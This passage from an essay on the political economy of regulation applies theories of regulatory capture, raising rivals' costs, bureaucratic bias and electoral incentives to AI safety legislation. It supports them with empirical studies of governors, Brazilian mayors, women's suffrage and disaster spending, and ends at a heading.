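Such clues show who may have shaped a rule, but they do not show that it does harm. An audit that only one company's software can perform might still find dangerous faults. A Sunday sales ban might reduce drinking or move it to illegal suppliers, and bootleggers could profit either way, so someone has to measure drinking to find out which happened. The theory adds a list of features to check, because a profitable detail may have replaced a more protective one.

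### Yandle on AI

Yandle himself applied the theory to AI in Reason's *AI's Cozy Crony Capitalism*. In May 2023 OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, asked the US Senate for an agency that would license AI systems and could withdraw the licences of companies that broke safety standards. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, supported licensing and compared it to a driving test, and Google also called for regulation.

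Yandle saw Altman as both Baptist and bootlegger. Altman's talk of preventing human extinction was a moral appeal, and Yandle allowed that it "may well be altruistic", since nobody can know. But a company that helps write the standards for everyone else can also protect its early lead. Yandle worried more about continual meetings among companies, officials and citizen groups than about a fixed rule. He singled out "sandboxes", in which companies test new products with regulators. These can help firms deal with uncertain rules, but they also let competitors learn what the others are developing while officials look on. He feared that firms would start to behave like a cartel, and that major new products would come only from companies and countries that stayed outside.

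His evidence consists of public statements and a plausible incentive. It doesn't establish that the companies wanted licensing because of the profit. His forecast about a federal licence is untested because Congress has not created one. He also counted the products that a cartel might delay but didn't estimate the accidents that a licence might prevent, and the standard for good policy used here includes both.

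Companies can also have self-interested reasons to allege regulatory capture. A company that wants no rules at all can try to defeat a safety bill by claiming it would create a cartel, and this works best on people who already distrust large companies. Anyone who discounts OpenAI's praise of licensing because OpenAI might profit should be similarly skeptical when a competitor complains that licensing would ruin its business.

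### Raising rivals' costs

A company may gain from a rule that costs it money if the rule costs its competitors more. The economists Steven Salop and David Scheffman analysed this strategy in their 1983 article *Raising Rivals' Costs*. A company that tries to ruin competitors by cutting prices loses money first and can only hope to recover it later. If it raises their costs instead, they sell less or charge more straight away, and the company can profit even if none of them closes.

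Fixed costs make the strategy easy to carry out through regulation. Suppose a required audit costs every developer $5 million a year. That is 0.1% of revenue for a developer with $5 billion in annual sales and 25% for one with $20 million. If the audit drives five of the smaller developers out of business, they leave behind $100 million in sales. If the large developer wins half of those sales and keeps a fifth as profit, it gains $10 million a year. That is twice what it pays for its own audit, so it would back the law even if the audits found no problems.

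Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) reported Peltzman's view that rules with good effects on health or safety may still weaken competition. Large drug companies can bear the cost of proving a new medicine safe and effective far more easily than small innovators can. The Dodd-Frank reforms of 2010 aimed to make American banks safer, but their costs led many smaller banks to close.

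The AI example changes considerably if the law exempts small firms, for instance by applying only to developers with at least $500 million in annual revenue.

| Annual revenue | Audit cost as a share of revenue, no exemption | With the exemption |
|---|---|---|
| $20 million | 25% | 0% |
| $400 million | 1.25% | 0% |
| $500 million | 1% | 1% |
| $5 billion | 0.1% | 0.1% |

The small rivals stay in business, so the large company pays $5 million and still has to compete with them. It keeps an advantage over mid-sized rivals, since a company with $500 million in revenue pays ten times as large a share of its revenue. A 1% cost is unlikely to drive a healthy company out of business, though it could matter to one that is already losing money. The threshold also discourages companies just below it from growing. A company that grows from $499 million to $501 million gains $2 million in sales but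 has to pay $5 million.

If the large company still supports the law, a desire to raise small rivals' costs is no longer a good explanation. The company might want to prevent a stricter law, burden its mid-sized competitors or reassure customers, or it might believe that the audits work. It might also expect legislators to lower the threshold later. The exemption also weakens the law's protection, because a company with little revenue may be able to train a dangerous model. Legislators can reduce that problem by basing coverage partly on computing power, as some AI laws do.

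Stigler's argument that small firms have more influence in politics than in the market gives a reason to expect such exemptions. The oil quotas fitted this pattern. The smallest refineries received import quotas equal to 11.4% of the oil they processed each day, while the largest received 3.8%. An industry's biggest companies may therefore have to give up part of their advantage to get a law passed. Exempting small firms helps those firms, but it helps the public only if they are unlikely to cause serious harm.

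### Callander's race

In *Regulating AI* (2024), Steven Callander, a political economist at Stanford, described the regulation of a new technology as a race. A policymaker who acts at once doesn't know which rules are right, but if she waits to learn, the industry may grow strong enough to block her.

Slowing the industry does not necessarily help her, because Callander assumes that people learn about a technology's effects mostly by using it. Suppose she needs to observe 100 million users before she can write a good rule, and the industry can block any rule once it has 80 million. If she halves the industry's growth rate, it takes twice as long to reach either number, and the industry can still block the rule before she is ready to write it. To write it in time, she has to learn more from each user, perhaps through compulsory incident reports, or keep the industry's growth from turning into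 political power so quickly.

Callander argues that an industry's political power depends on how many votes it can deliver through its workers and suppliers, how sympathetic the public is to it, how much money it has and where its supporters live. Market size does not translate directly into these, since a company with high revenue but few employees may have plenty of money for campaigns but hardly any voters. As a warning, Callander cites the cryptocurrency industry, which used the market value of its largest firms to become the biggest political contributor of the 2024 American election cycle.

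Early companies can also lobby against later ones, for standards that suit their own technology. A newcomer that expects this has a reason to copy their approach, even if its own idea is better. For AI safety, this could mean that a safer design never gets tried. Callander regarded this kind of lock-in as pure waste because it brings no gain, whereas an early technology that stays ahead through practice has at least improved.

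Callander's first remedy is to shield policymaking from the industry's market power. Congress could give authority over AI to an independent agency before the industry is strong enough to choose its own regulator. Later legislators would find the agency hard to weaken, in part because most bills need a supermajority in the Senate. Callander preferred a new agency dedicated to AI, but conceded that the industry might capture an agency too. The supermajority rule would then make the captured agency hard to reform.

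His second remedy is to limit only the kinds of market power that turn into political power. For instance, regulators could keep the companies with the most money separate from those with many jobs and a popular message. The separate companies might then compete in politics and reveal what they know about one another's technology when they lobby. But Callander also cites his own work with H. Li, which found that policymakers find it harder to get companies to disclose possible harms when the market is more competitive. Political competition might still bring out facts that companies hide when they compete in the market, but the chapter is a verbal argument without data or a formal model, and it does not settle this.

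### Should safety advocates ask for rules at all?

Some people who worry about AI catastrophe have concluded that regulation is itself a danger. In an online debate, one side argued that political incentives would spoil AI rules as they had spoiled earlier ones, and pointed to whole classes of regulation that had done more harm than good. On this view, an advocate who asks for a careful safety law cannot control what legislators do with the request. The same side argued that public fear of AI helps whoever can use it, and cited Altman's welcome in Congress as an example.

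The other side replied that the overall record of a class of rules does not show what careful advocates achieved within it. In the early 2000s Germany funded solar power research that greatly benefited the climate. German energy policy also restricted nuclear power, but the people who pushed for solar research did not have to support that. They could not get a perfect energy policy, only decide whether to push for solar research within a flawed one. Safety advocates are likewise an organised, expert group competing with selfish interests, and if they withdraw, legislators will write AI rules without them.

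The sceptic accepted the point about narrow proposals but said that even specific advocacy is risky, because its appeal to fear can help other people pass bad laws. The reply also depends on an assumption about what would happen without the advocates' support. A better clause is a gain if AI regulation is coming anyway, but if a bill passes only because the advocates back it, they share responsibility for all of it, including the parts a large developer wrote.

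In Becker's terms, safety advocates can supply the political pressure that future victims cannot, but in Yandle's they may supply the moral case for a rule that mainly protects a company's profits. They have some control over which role they play because the developer needs their endorsement. If an amendment lets companies choose their own auditors, the safety groups can threaten to leave the coalition, which would leave the legislator in the earlier example with 6 points of support against a loss of 10. The threat works only if the groups read the amendment and would rather have no bill than a weak one.

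## How a motive can matter once the text of a rule is fixed

Once the audit bill becomes law, its backers' reasons may seem irrelevant. An inspector checks whether an outside auditor tested the model, the developer's lawyers read the statute to learn what it requires, and a judge applies the same words in a dispute. None of them needs to know that the senator wanted to be governor. If one state passed the law out of fear of pandemics and another passed the same law as a favour to a large developer, the developer would apparently face the same testing requirements in both.

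The argument works for a law that settles every case in advance. In *Incomplete Law* (2003), Pistor and Xu called a law complete if it covers every relevant case without ambiguity, everyone it binds agrees on what it means, and officials can enforce it literally once they have the facts. Pistor and Xu argued that no real law is complete.

The argument also assumes that people can tell what a text will do and that nobody will change it later. When people can't tell, the backers' motives are evidence about the rule. When the text leaves decisions open, the motives of whoever makes those decisions can shape them. And when a law needs continuing support, motives affect how long that support lasts. Motives can matter in these ways even if the public never resents the rule-makers and no court strikes the rule down because of their motives.

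### Evidence about a rule that is hard to judge

Suppose a legislator has one afternoon to read a long bill on AI audits. She thinks there is a 50% chance it would make people safer. Then she learns that a developer that would profit from the bill supports it. From experience, she believes that firms like this back 60% of the bills that would make people safer and 90% of those that would not, perhaps because effective audits would delay their own releases.

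Out of 200 bills like this one, 100 would help. The firm backs 60 of those and 90 of the other 100, so 60 of the 150 bills it backs would help. Its support should lower her estimate from 50% to 40%.

She then asks an independent expert to read the text. The expert approves 80% of helpful bills and 20% of the others. Among the 150 bills that the firm backs, the expert would approve 48 helpful ones and 18 others. If the expert approves this bill, the chance that it helps rises to 48 in 66, or about 73%. Without the firm's support, the same approval would have raised the chance to 80%.

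The firm's support matters less when the reading is more reliable:

| How much likelier the expert's approval is if the bill helps | Chance it helps, ignoring the firm | Chance it helps, given the firm's support | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equally likely (the reading is useless) | 50% | 40% | 10 points |
| 4 times | 80% | 73% | 7 points |
| 20 times | 95% | 93% | 2 points |
| 100 times | 99% | 98.5% | 0.5 points |

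The calculation requires the expert to be independent. If she bases her opinion on the developer's analysis, the legislator partly counts the same testimony twice.

The legislator's estimate falls because the firm backs useless bills more often than helpful ones (90% against 60%), not simply because it profits. If it backed 90% of bills whether or not they helped, her estimate would stay at 50%. An insurer that pays for AI accidents might back helpful bills more often than useless ones, and its self-interested support would then raise her estimate.

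Support that goes against the supporter's own interest is stronger evidence that a rule is good, because bad rules rarely get such support. Suppose a bill has a 50% chance of being helpful, and a developer that expects only costs from audits would support 30% of helpful bills and 5% of the others. The developer's support would raise that chance to 86%. Support from a campaign group that backs 95% of helpful bills and 85% of the others would raise it only to 53%, even if the group's motives are entirely good.

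*When Does It Take a Nixon to Go to China?* (Cukierman and Tommasi, 1998) models a similar effect in elections. The title refers to Richard Nixon, the American president who opened relations with communist China despite being known for opposing communism. In the model, politicians know more than voters about the state of the world, but voters cannot simply take their word because they are unsure of the politicians' ideology. Under some conditions, a governing party's chances of winning an election rise as its proposal becomes less typical of the party. Cukierman and Tommasi say that a policy's credibility depends on the pairing of policymaker and policy. By this logic, voters would learn more from an AI safety law proposed by a politician who usually opposes regulation than from the same law proposed by one who usually favours it.

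An apparent sacrifice can be misleading, though. A developer that supports a costly audit law may be trying to avoid a costlier licensing law, so the legislator should compare the bill with the rule the developer expects if the bill fails. A politician who knows that unexpected proposals win trust also has a selfish reason to make one.

As Wittman argued, voters can use backers' interests in this way when they can't study a measure themselves. Lupia's *Shortcuts Versus Encyclopedias* (1994) used a survey of Californians to examine whether poorly informed voters could cope with five complicated insurance initiatives. He later argued in the Los Angeles Times article *Are the State's Voters Up to the Task?* that party labels and endorsements are the most effective substitutes for detailed knowledge. An endorsement helps if voters know that the group wants what they want and that its members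 are well informed. A large AI developer is clearly well informed but may not want what voters want. A residents' group that opposes a data centre may share its neighbours' aims but know little about AI safety.

Better tools for reading bills could reduce the need for such shortcuts. *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (Carvão, Adler and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that scores how strongly an AI policy emphasises each of five aims: safety and security, national security, civil and human rights, antitrust, and industrial policy. A legislator could use it to see that a supposed safety bill is mostly about industrial policy. But the tool measures emphasis rather than effectiveness, so a bill that discusses safety at length might score well on safety even if it lets developers pick lenient auditors. Carvão and colleagues hold that all policy analysis involves value judgments,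 and they publish their scoring criteria so that users can dispute them.

### What the text leaves to officials

The text of the audit law isn't enough to predict all its effects, because it leaves some questions open. If a developer abandons a training run and starts again, does the first run count towards the $100 million threshold? Is an auditor "outside" if the developer is its biggest customer? Someone has to decide, and if that person wants to help the developer, they can do so without changing the law's text.

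Economists first studied this problem in contracts. *Incomplete Contracts and Control* (Hart, 2017) gives the example of a power plant built next to a coal mine. Their contract fixes the quantity, quality and price of coal for many years, but it can't name every possible impurity. Ten years later, ash turns out to matter, because coal with a lot of ash is cheaper to mine but more expensive to burn. The contract may allow the mine to supply it. The mine's owner can then demand a high price for cleaner coal, since bringing coal from elsewhere would be very expensive for the plant. The owner has what Hart called the residual control right, which is the power to decide matters the contract doesn't cover.

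The power plant's owner may foresee the problem and build midway between several mines, even though transport will cost more. Discretion over AI rules could have a similar effect. Even if no official has yet abused her power, a developer that expects an agency to use its approval as a bargaining chip may spend less on safety tests that only that agency accepts.

Pistor and Xu argued that laws have more gaps than contracts because they bind more people, cover more varied cases and last longer. Rapid technological change creates more gaps, and legislators sometimes leave others on purpose, knowing that courts will fill them. They called the power to interpret a law and extend it to new cases "residual lawmaking power". A court can use this power only when someone brings a case, while a regulator can start an investigation on her own. A regulator can therefore prevent more harm, but she can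 also choose whom not to investigate.

Writing more detail into a law reduces officials' discretion, but it gives self-interested backers more chances to shape the text. American legislatures once created companies by passing a special bill for each one. These bills could settle a company's case more fully than a general law, but the practice led to allegations of corruption, and companies kept seeking special bills to get advantages the general law did not offer. Delaware banned such bills in 1897. An AI law that named approved auditors would leave officials little to decide, but auditors would lobby to be on the list.

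Pistor and Xu assumed that legislators, courts and regulators all try to serve the public. Their theory explains why someone must have discretion, but not what happens when that person has other aims.

### When a biased official does better

*The Motivation and Bias of Bureaucrats* (Prendergast, 2007) argues that officials with discretion should often be biased rather than neutral, sometimes in favour of the people they deal with and sometimes against them. An earlier version of the paper (2004) explains the reasoning in more detail.

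In an AI version of the model, an official would decide whether a developer may release a system. She can investigate carefully or do the minimum. Her superiors can't see how hard she works, and they check only some of her decisions. Paying her enough to make her fear dismissal would help, but it is expensive. An official who wants the developer to succeed, or to fail, has another reason to investigate carefully if careful decisions make that outcome more likely.

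So what matters is whether the developer gains or loses from accurate decisions:

1. Let G be what the developer gains from releasing a safe system, and B what it gains from releasing a dangerous one. B is negative if the developer would rather be stopped.
2. A careful official prevents wrongful refusals. If appeals would have reversed a share a of them anyway, this is worth G(1 − a) to the developer.
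3. She also prevents wrongful approvals. If reviewers would have caught a share c of them anyway, this costs the developer B(1 − c).
4. If G(1 − a) is larger than B(1 − c), the developer benefits from accuracy and a friendly official works harder. If it is smaller, a hostile official works harder.

With invented numbers, the best official changes with the developer's incentives and its success on appeal:

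| Developer's situation | G | B | a | c | G(1 − a) | B(1 − c) | Who works harder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| An accident would ruin it | 10 | −5 | 50% | 10% | 5 | −4.5 | Friendly official |
| It profits even from a dangerous release and rarely wins appeals | 10 | 8 | 10% | 10% | 9 | 7.2 | Friendly official |
| It profits even from a dangerous release and wins half its appeals | 10 | 8 | 50% | 10% | 5 | 7.2 | Hostile official |

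Like the developer in the first row, a heart patient wants surgery only if he needs it, and a doctor who cares about him will diagnose him carefully. A tax cheat wants to avoid an audit at least as much as an honest taxpayer does, so a suspicious tax inspector does better than a sympathetic one. Prendergast cited a 1964 survey in which 83% of social workers considered service to clients an important goal and only 9% said the same of obligations to taxpayers or the general public. Studies described police officers as suspicious of people. These attitudes fit the theory, but they don't show that either group performs better because of them.

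Large AI developers probably resemble the third row more often than the second. They can afford to appeal a refusal, while the people whom a wrongly approved system might harm don't know they have reason to complain. This favours inspectors who are sceptical of the industry and makes officials who hope to work for a developer later a poor choice.

This result depends on the model's assumption that the official's superiors can see what she has found, so her bias affects how hard she looks but not what she reports. If a hostile official could hide a favourable test, she could hurt the developer more easily that way than by investigating carefully. Hostility towards a single company also differs from scepticism about an industry, because an official who wants to punish a company for criticising the governor may investigate it thoroughly and neglect its rivals. Bias is therefore more useful when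 officials must publish their evidence and use a fixed method to choose which companies to inspect.

A government also can't easily choose officials with the bias it wants. If it can't see applicants' views, the job may attract both the people it wants most and those it wants least. Someone who strongly disagrees with a policy may accept modest pay and a higher risk of dismissal for the chance to obstruct it, while people with mild views go elsewhere. Higher pay can make the problem worse by attracting people who want only the salary. Prendergast expected this sorting only in jobs with real discretion, not among clerks who stamp driving licence forms. A new AI safety agency might therefore attract both people who fear AI disasters and people who want to protect the industry.

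This prediction assumes that applicants care about what happens to the developer, regardless of who makes the decision. By the same logic, an army would attract pacifists, because a pacifist would shoot fewer people than the soldier he replaced. Prendergast acknowledged that people who mind taking part themselves would behave differently.

### Evidence from procurement officers

*Ideology and Performance in Public Organizations* (Spenkuch, Teso and Xu, 2023) provides direct evidence that an official's political agreement with her leaders affects her work. The study matched American federal personnel records from 1997 to 2019 with voter registrations, then examined contracts handled by more than 15,000 procurement officers, who choose the government's suppliers and monitor their work. Most federal civil servants keep their jobs when the president changes, so the same officer may agree politically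 with her leaders under one president and disagree under the next.

When officers belonged to a different party from their leaders, cost overruns were higher by about 1% of the initial contract value, which is about 6% of the average overrun. The effect was concentrated in large, complex contracts, where an officer's effort probably matters most, and it appeared around both the Bush–Obama and the Obama–Trump transitions. These officers did not get noticeably different work. Spenkuch and colleagues suspected that low morale was the cause, because federal employees surveyed reported more effort and a stronger sense of their organisation's mission when their own party held the White House.

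Because the comparison holds the officer constant, differences in ability are unlikely to explain the result. The result supports the claim that people doing the same job perform differently when their attitudes to its purpose change. It doesn't show that a law works worse because its sponsors wanted votes, since the study measured officers' party affiliation, not legislators' motives. AI inspectors have different tasks from these officers, so the effect on them could be larger or smaller.

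The study also suggests a limit on how much a sponsor's motive can affect enforcement. Political appointees held only about 0.24% of federal positions, and the party balance of the career civil service did not shift with the president. If career staff enforce the audit law, the senator's wish to please a donor may never influence the person who inspects the donor, but it can if the senator's allies write the definitions, grant the exemptions or appoint the agency's head.

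### How long support lasts

A large developer that backs audits because they burden its rivals has no reason to keep backing them once the rivals can run them cheaply. If it falls behind a richer competitor, it may want the audit law repealed. Its support can disappear even though the audits still prevent accidents.

Policymakers who sincerely believe in a policy may also abandon it when conditions change. *Credibility of Policies versus Credibility of Policymakers* examines a government that has promised to keep its currency at a fixed value. Even a tough government may devalue if unemployment rises too high, though people usually judge its promise by how firmly it seems to believe in it. A governor who sincerely believes in AI audits might likewise suspend them during a recession or when a foreign competitor takes the lead.

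An advantage of interests is that outsiders can often see them change. A developer's market share and audit costs are easier to track than a governor's beliefs. Some interests also grow after a law passes. Auditors who earn their living from the law will defend it for as long as it pays them, even if its original sponsors change their minds.

Combining different kinds of support can make a law last longer. Suppose that each year a company has a 20% chance of losing its interest in a law, and a safety group has a 10% chance of losing its conviction. After five years, there is a 33% chance that the company still supports the law and a 59% chance that the safety group does. If these changes are independent, there is a 72% chance that at least one still supports it. This helps if either can defend the law alone. Defending a law may be easier than passing it, because a statute usually stays in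 force until someone assembles the votes to repeal it.

Losing support does more damage to a law that needs regular action from legislators. They have to fund the agency that enforces it each year and may have to renew the law if it has an expiry date. They may also need to update its training-cost threshold, because a cost that singles out the most capable models today may not do so in three years. A company that got what it wanted from the original text might leave the law in place but stop lobbying for the agency's budget.

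### Arguing about motives in public

Even if motives matter in these ways, discussing them can spoil a debate. In *Assume Bad Faith* (2023), the blogger Zack M. Davis compared two rules for arguing with people who may have hidden motives. One is to discuss only the merits of what they say. The other, which he called "full-contact psychoanalysis", lets each side question the other's motives as well.

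He illustrated the problem with a factory owner who wants to build on wetlands and an environmentalist who wants to stop him. The regulator is allowed to block the factory only to protect birds, so the two argue about whether the factory's gas makes birds sad, though neither cares much about the answer. The public may end up with false beliefs about the gas. If someone can say openly what each side wants, the two may be able to bargain over the land without arguing about the science. Others can then also allow for the chance that each side picked its studies to suit its case.

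Davis thought most people should usually stick to the merits, because questioning motives well is difficult. He would turn to motives mainly when someone keeps evading an argument, and then suggest a specific motive rather than accuse them generally of bad faith. Critics replied that people assume good faith partly to prevent spirals of distrust, and that honest people can disagree for a long time because they start from different beliefs.

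Both points came up in an online discussion of a proposed AI regulator. One participant agreed with critics that industry might capture the agency, but suspected that they really opposed it because they did not expect an AI catastrophe. He still thought it better not to analyse one another's motives. Another participant answered that a flaw in the proposal was still a flaw whatever else the critics believed.

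A critic's motives are irrelevant when anyone can check the flaw the critic points out. If a critic says the audit law has no penalty for a false report, legislators can look for the penalty. Motives deserve discussion when a claim rests on the speaker's word, as when a developer says that only its own testing method is safe, or when legislators are deciding who will have discretion. A legislator can often test a suspected motive without accusing anyone. She might propose letting companies use any testing method that finds the same faults. If the developer then withdraws its support without giving a safety reason, she has learned something about why it backed the bill.

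### Signs to look for in real cases

Each of the three ways in which motives matter leaves records that outsiders can check, though an innocent explanation is usually possible too.

| Route | What to check | Sign that a motive mattered | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence | Exemptions and definitions in the text | An exemption fits a backer's product, and nobody gives a safety reason for it | The exempt product poses little risk |
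| Discretion | Inspections, waivers and fines | Officials treat backers more leniently than rivals for the same conduct | The rivals' violations were more serious |
| Durability | Amendments, budgets and renewals | Backers try to weaken the law soon after it stops benefiting them | New evidence shows that the law doesn't work |

Enforcement records need particular care because a gap in fines can have causes other than favouritism. Suppose an agency issues fines for 3 of 30 late safety reports from companies that funded the governor's campaign and for 12 of 30 from other companies. The donors' reports may have been a day late and the others three months late. A researcher could compare reports that were equally late, and then check whether the gap closes when a governor with different donors takes office under the same law. For amendments, the order of events matters most. A company that seeks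 a weaker law just after its rivals meet the standard, and before anyone has published new evidence about the audits, is more suspect than one that waits for the evidence.

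## Studies of politicians with and without a reason to seek votes

The political agency model predicts that a governor who cannot run again because of a term limit will govern differently from one who can. Comparing the two can show how wanting votes affects policy. Term limits are useful for this comparison because states rarely write them with a particular tax or safety rule in mind. Researchers can also study laws that extend the right to vote, since politicians then want votes as much as before but have to win them from different people.

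Researchers have used both of these to study taxes, stolen money and children's health, and have used election results to study disaster spending. None of these studies is about AI policy, so their relevance to an AI rule depends on how closely the rule resembles what the researchers measured.

### Governors who cannot run again

Besley and Case (1995), in *Does electoral accountability affect economic policy choices*, compared US governors from 1950 to 1986. For each state and year, they estimated an equation of this form:

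policy = the state's usual level + that year's national level + γ × (1 if the governor cannot run again, 0 if she can) + other influences

The other influences include state income and the make-up of the population. The number γ is the average difference a binding term limit makes, after accounting for lasting differences between states and changes that affected the whole country.

Taxes, spending and other policies responded to a binding term limit, but clearly only when the governor was a Democrat. States with term limits therefore went through a fiscal cycle, and Besley and Case found that state income fell when the limit was binding. This suggests that residents lost something when their governor no longer needed their votes. But the basic agency model doesn't explain why the governor's party would matter.

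The main threat to the inference is that governors who cannot run again often differ from those who can in more than their incentives. In a state with a two-term limit, they have already won re-election once, so they have more experience and voters have had a chance to reject them. The estimate of γ therefore combines the effect of losing the incentive to seek votes with the effect of the higher average ability of people who win re-election.

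*Disentangling Accountability and Competence in Elections* separates the effects of accountability and competence. Some states have allowed governors only one term, so a first-term governor who cannot run again can be compared with one who can. Both are new to the job and differ only in their incentive. Comparing governors in different terms who face the same limit isolates competence. Economic growth was higher, and taxes, spending and borrowing costs were lower, under governors who could run again. The same was true of re-elected governors compared with first-term ones, and the two effects were of similar size.

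This helps explain why the simple difference between the two kinds of governor faded over the century. Suppose wanting re-election and the competence of a re-elected governor each add half a point to growth. A second-term governor who faces a limit gets only the half point from competence, so she performs about as well as a first-term governor who can run again, who gets only the half point from wanting re-election. A researcher who ignored competence would wrongly conclude that elections make no difference.

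Term limits may leave voters better off even if politicians behave worse in their last term. Smart and Sturm, in *Term Limits and Electoral Accountability*, pointed out that a limit makes office less valuable, as a lower salary does in Besley's model. First-term conduct then reveals more about a politician's own preferences, so voters can judge more accurately whom to re-elect.

List and Sturm (2006) studied governors' environmental policies from 1960 to 2000 and found that electoral incentives strongly affected them. Many economists have doubted that elections control such secondary issues, because voters have little reason to follow them, and have assumed that lobbyists decide them instead. In List and Sturm's model, an incumbent adjusts a secondary policy to attract extra voters. Of the studies of governors, this one is probably the closest to AI, because few people choose a governor for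 her AI policy, whereas taxes are a central issue in most elections. However, a strong electoral incentive does not necessarily improve policy. A governor who wants the votes of people who care about a single issue will move towards whatever those people want, which may be weaker rules.

### Brazilian mayors and random audits

Corruption is harder to study than taxes because officials hide it. Brazil's federal government audits how randomly selected municipalities spend federal money, so being audited doesn't mean that somebody complained about the mayor. Ferraz and Finan (2011), in *Electoral Accountability and Corruption*, used the audit reports to compare mayors who could seek another term with mayors who had reached the term limit.

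Mayors who could run again misappropriated 27% fewer resources than mayors in their final term, according to Ferraz and Finan's 2009 working paper. In an earlier version, Ferraz and Finan (2007), *Electoral Accountability and Corruption in Local Governments*, the share of money misappropriated was 57% higher under mayors in their final term, or equivalently 36% lower under mayors who could run again. The difference is statistically significant in both versions, but its size depends on the method of analysis.

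Audits were assigned at random, but mayors were not randomly assigned to first or final terms. A mayor in his final term has won twice and has had years to learn how to steal or avoid detection. If mayors get better at stealing with practice, the comparison overstates the effect of seeking re-election. It understates the effect if voters tend to remove the worst thieves, since second-term mayors should then be the more honest group. A mayor who hopes for re-election also has more reason to conceal theft, so some of the 27% difference could come from better concealment rather than less stealing.

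The effect was larger in municipalities where people had less access to information and where courts were less likely to punish corruption. The finding about information fits poorly with a simple version of the agency model, which would suggest that elections restrain mayors most where voters learn most. Perhaps a strong press and strong courts also restrain mayors in their last term, which leaves less for elections to add. In that case, the wish for votes matters most where other safeguards are weak.

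Ferraz and Finan (2006) provide more direct evidence that information helps voters. In *Exposing Corrupt Politicians*, they compared municipalities audited before an election with those audited after it. The audit policy reduced incumbents' chances of re-election by about 20%, and by more where there was a local radio station. So publishing an audit before people vote can lead them to punish neglect or theft, as the models predict, but much depends on whether anyone reports the findings. Ferraz and Finan also noted that even well-informed voters may keep a corrupt mayor who gives them benefits or shares their ideology.

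### Women's suffrage and child deaths

When American states gave women the vote, politicians suddenly had many new voters to please. States passed suffrage laws between 1869 and 1920, 29 of the 48 before the Nineteenth Amendment imposed women's suffrage on the rest. *Women's Preferences and Child Survival in American History* (Miller 2006), a draft of an article published in 2008, compares the change in each state after women got the vote with changes in other states at the same time.

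State and local spending on public health rose by roughly 20% after suffrage in Miller's draft, and the published article gives a larger figure for local spending. Child mortality fell by 8–15%. In 1900, one in five urban American children died before the age of five. Miller credited suffrage and its consequences with nearly a tenth of the fall in child mortality between 1900 and 1930.

Much of the money went on teaching families simple hygiene, such as boiling milk and washing hands, which scientists had only recently shown to prevent disease. Suffrage reduced deaths only from diphtheria, meningitis and diarrhoeal disease, all leading infectious causes of death in children. If the suffrage states had merely been getting richer, one would expect deaths from other causes to have fallen too.

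Historical evidence also suggests that politicians acted from self-interest. In 1921, when nobody yet knew how women would vote, Congress passed the Sheppard–Towner Act, which gave the federal Children's Bureau over $1 million a year for the health of mothers and children. Miller quotes a historian who concluded that the "principal force moving Congress was fear of being punished at the polls". Over the next seven years, the Bureau's programme set up 2,978 permanent prenatal centres and visited more than 3 million homes.

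One objection is that states chose when to let women vote, so a state where reformers were gaining influence might have both passed a suffrage law and spent more on children. Miller found no unusual change in child mortality just before the laws, and state characteristics in 1900 didn't predict when they passed. His best evidence is probably that suffrage had similar effects in states that chose it and in states that had it imposed on them, since the second group didn't choose the date. But the second group all got suffrage in 1920, so anything else that affected those states around then could look like an effect of suffrage.

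Later work supports the broad finding but suggests that politicians' attention faded. Kose, Kuka and Shenhav (2018) found that exposure to women's suffrage throughout childhood gave Black children, who had averaged 5.2 years of schooling, about one more year. White children in the South gained about as much. Moehling and Thomasson (2012), in *The Political Economy of Saving Mothers and Babies*, found that the timing of suffrage affected whether states joined the Sheppard–Towner programme, but had no influence on public health spending after Congress let the programme end in 1929. Morgan-Collins (2018) noted that public spending rose after women got the vote, especially on maternity and education, but that some of this early success was later reversed. Legislators who act because they fear new voters may stop once that fear proves exaggerated.

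A rough parallel is the Voting Rights Act of 1965, which protected Black voters in places with a history of keeping them from the polls. Public Health Post's *Righting Wrongs with Rights* describes a study by Rushovich and colleagues that compared infant deaths between 1959 and 1980 in counties covered by the act with those in other counties. The researchers concluded that the act saved thousands of Black infants. Civil rights reforms and new federal health programmes were also changing medical care in those years, so the act's own effect is hard to isolate.

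### Disaster relief and preparedness

The evidence so far is fairly encouraging about votes as a motive, but the results for disaster policy are much less so. In *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, Healy and Malhotra (2009) used American county votes in the five presidential elections from 1988 to 2004 to test whether the president's party did better in a county after the federal government spent more there on disaster relief, such as payments to farmers for lost crops, or on preparedness, such as flood control. They allowed for each county's usual voting, its previous vote and national swings.

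The table shows how many percentage points of the vote the president's party gained if spending rose from $1 to $10 per person. The ranges are 95% confidence intervals calculated from the published standard errors.

| Type of spending | Estimated gain | Range |
|---|---|---|
| All relief | 0.77 | 0.33 to 1.22 |
| Relief paid directly to individuals | 0.89 | 0.46 to 1.32 |
| Relief for the community, such as clearing debris | −0.09 | −0.62 to 0.45 |
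| Preparedness | −0.23 | −0.58 to 0.12 |

Voters rewarded relief spending, but the data show no reward for preparedness spending. The range of estimates for preparedness rules out a reward close to the size of the one for relief. Healy and Malhotra estimated that the president's party gained one extra vote for about $27,000 of relief.

A county that had given the president's party one more percentage point of its vote at the last election received 1.8% more relief. If officials sent relief to places where they expected to gain votes anyway, some of the votes that seem to reward relief would have come without it. The link between relief and votes held when Healy and Malhotra controlled for income and other federal spending, and when they used a different statistical method, but they couldn't rule out this explanation.

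Their estimate of what preparedness is worth takes three steps:

1. A 1% increase in preparedness spending over two presidential terms reduced disaster damage in the next term by 0.105%, with a standard error of 0.042.
2. Damage averaged $47 billion a term, so this saved about $49.4 million. The extra spending cost $6.7 million, so each dollar saved about $7.37 within one term.
3. Protection lasts longer than one term. Allowing for 6% wear a year and a 4% interest rate, each dollar saved about $15 in total.

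The standard error in the first step implies a range of roughly $3 to $27 for the $15 figure. Even $3 would be a good return. The main worry is that preparedness money tends to go to places that have just had a disaster, where damage would probably have fallen anyway. Healy and Malhotra therefore controlled for past damage, which reduced the estimated effect but didn't remove it. The $15 is also an average, and the next project would probably save less if the government had already built the most urgent ones.

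From 1985 to 2004, the federal government spent far more on disaster relief than on preparedness, as these votes would lead one to expect. It spent an average of $3.05 billion a year on relief and $195 million on preparedness. Healy and Malhotra calculated that another $1 per person for preparedness before the 2000 election, about $291 million in all, would have left the public about $4 billion better off.

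### Why voters ignored preparedness

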